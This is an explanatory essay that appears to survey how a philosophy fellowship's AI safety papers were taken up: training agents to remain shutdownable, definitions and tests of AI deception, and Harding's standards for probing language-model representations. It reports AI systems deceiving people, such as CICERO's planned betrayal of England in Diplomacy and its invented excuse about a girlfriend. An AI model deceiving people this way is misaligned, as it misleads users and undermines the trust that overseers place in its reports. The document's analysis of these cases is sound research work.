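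Thornley and his collaborators ran all the DReST experiments described here. They credit the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research with helping to start the project. Thorstad analyses the method closely in his paper, as an example of what he thinks goes wrong when researchers overestimate the danger, but he ran no experiments with it.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also suggests how a company could use the method. Developers would keep the reinforcement-learning environments they already planned and add clear ways for an agent to affect how long it runs, such as ending its work early, asking for more time or spending resources to stay on. They would then train the agent with DReST. The paper does not report that any company has adopted this suggestion, and its authors call their results "early evidence".

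## Who cites the papers, and what they use them for

Few fellowship papers have led to experiments, but other writers cite several of them for a definition, a standard of evidence or an argument to answer. Two of the papers deal with technical subjects. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, collected cases in which AI systems had learned to mislead people. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asked what it means to say that a model represents something, a question philosophers had hardly discussed for current language models.

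Citation counts are of limited use for comparing the papers. The website Awesome LLM Papers lists 79 citations for the survey by Park and colleagues, but doesn't give the date of the count or the index it came from. It also dates the journal article to 2023, when only the preprint existed. The article appeared in *Patterns*, a Cell Press journal, on 10 May 2024. Citation services may merge the preprint and the article or count them separately, so their totals can differ considerably.

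Even a reliable citation total wouldn't measure the philosophers' contribution alone. Goldstein shares first authorship of the survey with Peter Park, who was at MIT, and the other three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety. One of them, Aidan O'Gara, had run an experiment that the survey describes, in which GPT-4 "killed" other players in a text game and convinced the survivors that it was innocent. Technical researchers may cite the survey because they know its co-authors, or because surveys are convenient to cite. Harding, by contrast, wrote alone for a philosophy journal. Even a much higher citation count for the survey would therefore be weak evidence that it contains the better philosophy.

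Many citations are passing mentions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, name the survey once, in a list of works on why detecting deception matters. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, cites Gallow and Thornley as examples of using decision theory to model individual AI systems. Hilary Greaves, a former director of that institute, was one of the fellows' guest speakers. Cappelen and colleagues rely on Gallow's result about instrumental convergence, but one of those colleagues, Goldstein, was a fellow with Gallow. Citations like these show, unsurprisingly, that philosophers close to the fellowship know the papers.

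### A definition that leaves out intentions

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve something other than telling the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating a text. The word "systematic" excludes accidents. People ordinarily explain deception by what the deceiver believes and wants, but the definition doesn't require beliefs or wants because it is controversial whether AI systems have them. Park and colleagues think that, for reducing risk, it is enough to ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human.

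Park and colleagues' main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta had tried to make it "largely honest and helpful", but Park and colleagues went through records of its games and found lies that Meta's paper hadn't reported. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. It had planned the invasion before making the promise, so it hadn't just changed its plans afterwards. In another game, its servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, CICERO said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

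Other cases are less like lying. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game *StarCraft II*, learned to send troops as a distraction. Language models repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis. The survey counts this as deception too, because the training rewards imitation, not accuracy.

Most of the philosophy is in an appendix, where the authors argue that AI systems may well have beliefs and goals. They rely on the popular theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, and refer readers to other work by Goldstein for a fuller argument. The survey's conclusions, like the ones about language agents, don't depend on this argument.

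The definition suits a regulator, who has to act on what a system does and can't wait for a theory of machine minds. But it groups CICERO's promise to England with the myth about knuckles, and they need different remedies. Better training text might get rid of the myth, but it wouldn't stop a system from lying when lying helps it win games.

### Who adopted it and who didn't

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the survey's definition, broadly accepts its categories of risk, and uses both as the starting point for its own analysis. It moves many of the malicious uses, such as fraud, under persuasion and manipulation, and concentrates on AI systems that deceive the people testing them. The survey had treated such deception mainly as a way of losing control of AI. The later paper proposes that it would also make many other serious risks worse,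 which is plausible, since developers rely on the same tests to find those risks.

*AI Deception*, a policy brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the survey first among its further resources, which also include the *International AI Safety Report*. But the brief uses its own definition, under which an AI deceives when it misleads others about what it knows, intends or can do. That definition covers CICERO's promise but not a model that repeats a myth without misrepresenting what it knows.

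A much larger survey, also called *AI Deception*, came from a team led mainly from Peking University. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, cite Park and colleagues in passing and then borrow a different definition from biologists' work on how animals signal to each other. They imagine a system that sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three things are true:

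- The receiver's action benefits the system, or could.
- The action makes sense given what the receiver now believes.
- That belief doesn't match the system's own, whether or not it is false.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses another rival definition, adapted from Ward and colleagues. Under it, an algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false statement but doesn't operate as though the statement were true. The algorithm needn't benefit from the deception. The definitions classify ordinary lies the same way but differ on other cases.

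| Case | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system regularly tells users something it treats as false, to get better ratings | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| A system repeats a myth it learned by imitating text and also relies on itself | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| A system tells someone a falsehood it treats as false, and gains nothing | Deception only if part of a pattern that serves some other aim | Not deception | Deception |
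| A system profits by convincing a buyer of something it treats as false, but which happens to be true | Not deception | Deception | Not deception |

Of the three definitions, only Park and colleagues' does not depend on what the system itself takes to be true. This makes it the easiest to apply from outside the system, but it is also why the definition covers the myth about knuckles.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the most detailed objection. He imagines a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and not admit it. No part of the machine aims to mislead anyone, but a researcher who looks only at the output will call it deceitful.

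This example doesn't quite refute Park and colleagues. With fair coins, the machine's reports match its actions half the time, so it produces no systematic pattern. Weighting the coins so that the machine usually traded and denied it would create a pattern, but the machine still wouldn't be pursuing any outcome. The example works better against experiments that infer a deceptive motive from a few striking transcripts.

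Shkolnikov also describes a better test, which compares a model's tendency to tell useful and useless lies. A model that has traded on a tip in a simulated stock market can protect its winnings by denying the trade, but one that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours only the useful lie, it is probably responding to the advantage of misleading someone, but if it favours both, it may just be unreliable. He recommends comparing the scores the model gives to possible answers, because a model that gives the truth a probability of 90% will still lie in about one in ten sampled answers.

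In experiments on two families of open-weight models, he found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism people might infer from it. He also found evidence that what the recipient knows can affect whether a model prefers to mislead. Even then, he argues, the aim of misleading may have come from the prompt or the training text, as when someone reads a misleading script aloud.

Shkolnikov writes that the survey's definition can be useful for classifying risks but is "too coarse for mechanistic attribution". Park and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they wrote that their interest was more behavioural than philosophical. The two sides still disagree about cases like the myth, where Shkolnikov seems right that favouring a false sentence because it is common differs from favouring it because it misleads.

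### When a model represents something

The rival definitions raise the question of how to find out what a system takes to be true. Harding's paper is about a simpler version of this question, whether a language model represents grammatical properties of the sentences it reads.

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Machine-learning researchers often call any such list a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, and Harding argues that researchers need the stricter sense when they explain a model's mistakes. She turns three of the philosophers' conditions into tests. To represent a property, the activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent it.

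In one of her examples, BERT, an early language model from Google, has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". It correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". One explanation is that it represents the subject, "man", as singular.

To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that looks only at the activations and guesses whether the subject is singular or plural. Let Z be the property and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

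I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activations are known. The probe's expected loss, a measure of how bad its guesses are, can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

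But the rest of the model might not use this information. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations so that probes become less certain whether the subject is singular, then check whether the model does worse in the expected way. BERT should now assign "waves" and "wave" about equal probability. A journal referee gave Harding an example of the wrong kind of failure. If a model switches from the correct "is" to "was" after "the man with the children", it has done worse, but both verbs are singular, so the change isn't evidence that the model was using number.

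The alteration must also change nothing else. If it disrupted BERT's analysis of the whole sentence, BERT might fail for that reason instead. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same outputs as before. Because nobody knows how the later layers use the activations, she also wants the result to hold for every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

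To test for misrepresentation, a researcher instead corrects the suspected error and checks whether the model's output improves. In another of Harding's imagined cases, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the result supports the researcher's explanation.

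No experiment can fully meet these standards, because there are too many possible probes and too many other properties to check. Harding offers them as an ideal that experiments can approach, for example by training several probes and comparing the effects of a deliberate change in the activations with those of random changes of the same size.

Researchers had already tested whether models use the information that probes find. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a technical survey that Harding cites, describes experiments that altered activations to find out. Some found that probes identify features the model uses, and others found that they don't always. Harding didn't present this test as new. She added a general account of what such experiments should control for and what would count as a mistaken representation. She also distinguished probes that merely locate information from probes that stand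 in for the rest of the model.

### From grammar to belief

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Harding's conditions to assess other people's earlier experiments. In some of them, researchers erased information about grammatical number from different layers of BERT and measured how well it still matched verbs to subjects. The paper sorts the findings by condition, treating a successful probe as evidence of information, a drop in performance after erasure as evidence of use, and an improvement after correction as evidence of misrepresentation. It concludes that the experiments give preliminary support to the claim that language models represent syntax. This use of the conditions is close to what Harding wanted, which was to help researchers organise the large literature on probes.

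*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives her paper as an example of how philosophers can guide researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the insides of neural networks. It adds that other theories of representation suggest methods that don't start from information. A recommendation like this is weaker evidence of influence than an experiment that follows the advice.

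*Representation in large language models* (2025) responds to Harding instead. On her account, activations represent something only relative to a task, so the same activations might represent number in one task and not in another. The paper accepts this for particular applications but argues that it would make an overall theory insufficiently general. It also rejects her condition about misrepresentation, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce success. For instance, most of an oversensitive smoke alarm's warnings are false, but it still protects the house. Harding had partly allowed for this, writing that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse. Still, her test checks whether performance improves after correction, so it could miss errors that are harmless or even helpful.

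Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a model's activations count as a belief, a question closer to deception. They set four requirements, two of which correspond to Harding's conditions on information and use. The other two are not in her paper. A belief should be coherent, so a model that accepts a sentence should reject its negation. The same method of reading beliefs should also work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.

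Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why it is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to write "is" next. But a deceptive model needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, and will say different things because of them. Researchers therefore can't predict how changing a belief should affect a model's answers without knowing the model's goal.

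This matters for the deception survey's recommendation of more research on "AI lie detectors" that read a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann had tested two of the methods the survey cites and found that both failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. By their account, this prompted computer scientists to look for representations that hold up across such changes. Levinstein and Herrmann weren't writing fellowship papers, but like Harding they brought a philosophical standard to probes. Technical researchers responded after they showed that particular methods failed it, whereas Harding left it to others to apply the standard.

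Some citations of Harding's paper are even less informative than a recommendation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it in its bibliography among works on physics and explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also lists it, along with a later article by Harding and another fellow, Nathaniel Sharadin, on what it means for a model to have a capability. The works that make more use of her conditions mostly discuss how to interpret experiments.

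### A special issue and a yearly census

The Center for AI Safety aimed to recruit philosophers, so citations by philosophers count as success. In June 2023 it announced a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, edited by Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks, with submissions due by 1 November. The fellows also received $50,000 for a workshop to bring conceptual and technical researchers together.

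The journal has attracted work by other philosophers as well as several fellowship papers. One example is a paper by Christian Tarsney, which the online philosophy archive PhilArchive lists as forthcoming there. Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people usually apply to one another. Thorstad, who is also a philosopher, has written the longest replies to the fellows' arguments about shutdown and power.

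Acceptance into the special issue is only a partly independent judgment of a fellowship paper, because one editor was a fellow and the other ran the organisation that funded the work. Anonymous referees also read submissions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The problem doesn't apply to Harding's paper, which the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted.

Alignment researchers keep track of their field through a yearly list of research programmes, which a group of volunteers has published since 2023. The first edition, the *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, mentions the fellows in its opening remarks: "Whole new types of people are contributing, which is nice." It names "the CAIS philosophers" beside three other groups, including EleutherAI, a research collective that began online. The remarks are friendly but don't assess any of the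 fellows' arguments. They also say that the field was mostly combining methods that work on existing models, such as training on human feedback, curating data and restricting what a model can reach.

The later editions are larger but not much deeper. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) warns that its compilers spent only about an hour on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organizes about 800 links, and its compilers spent about two hours on each entry after processing a year of alignment papers and every post on the Alignment Forum. A listing therefore shows little more than that someone noticed the work.

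The format also favours research programmes over standalone papers. The 2025 table on the Shallow Review website gives each programme's summary, number of papers, estimated full-time staff and funders. The entry for defence against poisoned training data, for example, lists three papers and between five and twenty people. Thornley's project on shutdown would fit this table easily, because it has a method, collaborators and a series of results. Researchers can use Gallow's paper, which tests an argument, or Harding's, which sets a standard, without starting a programme that anyone would list.
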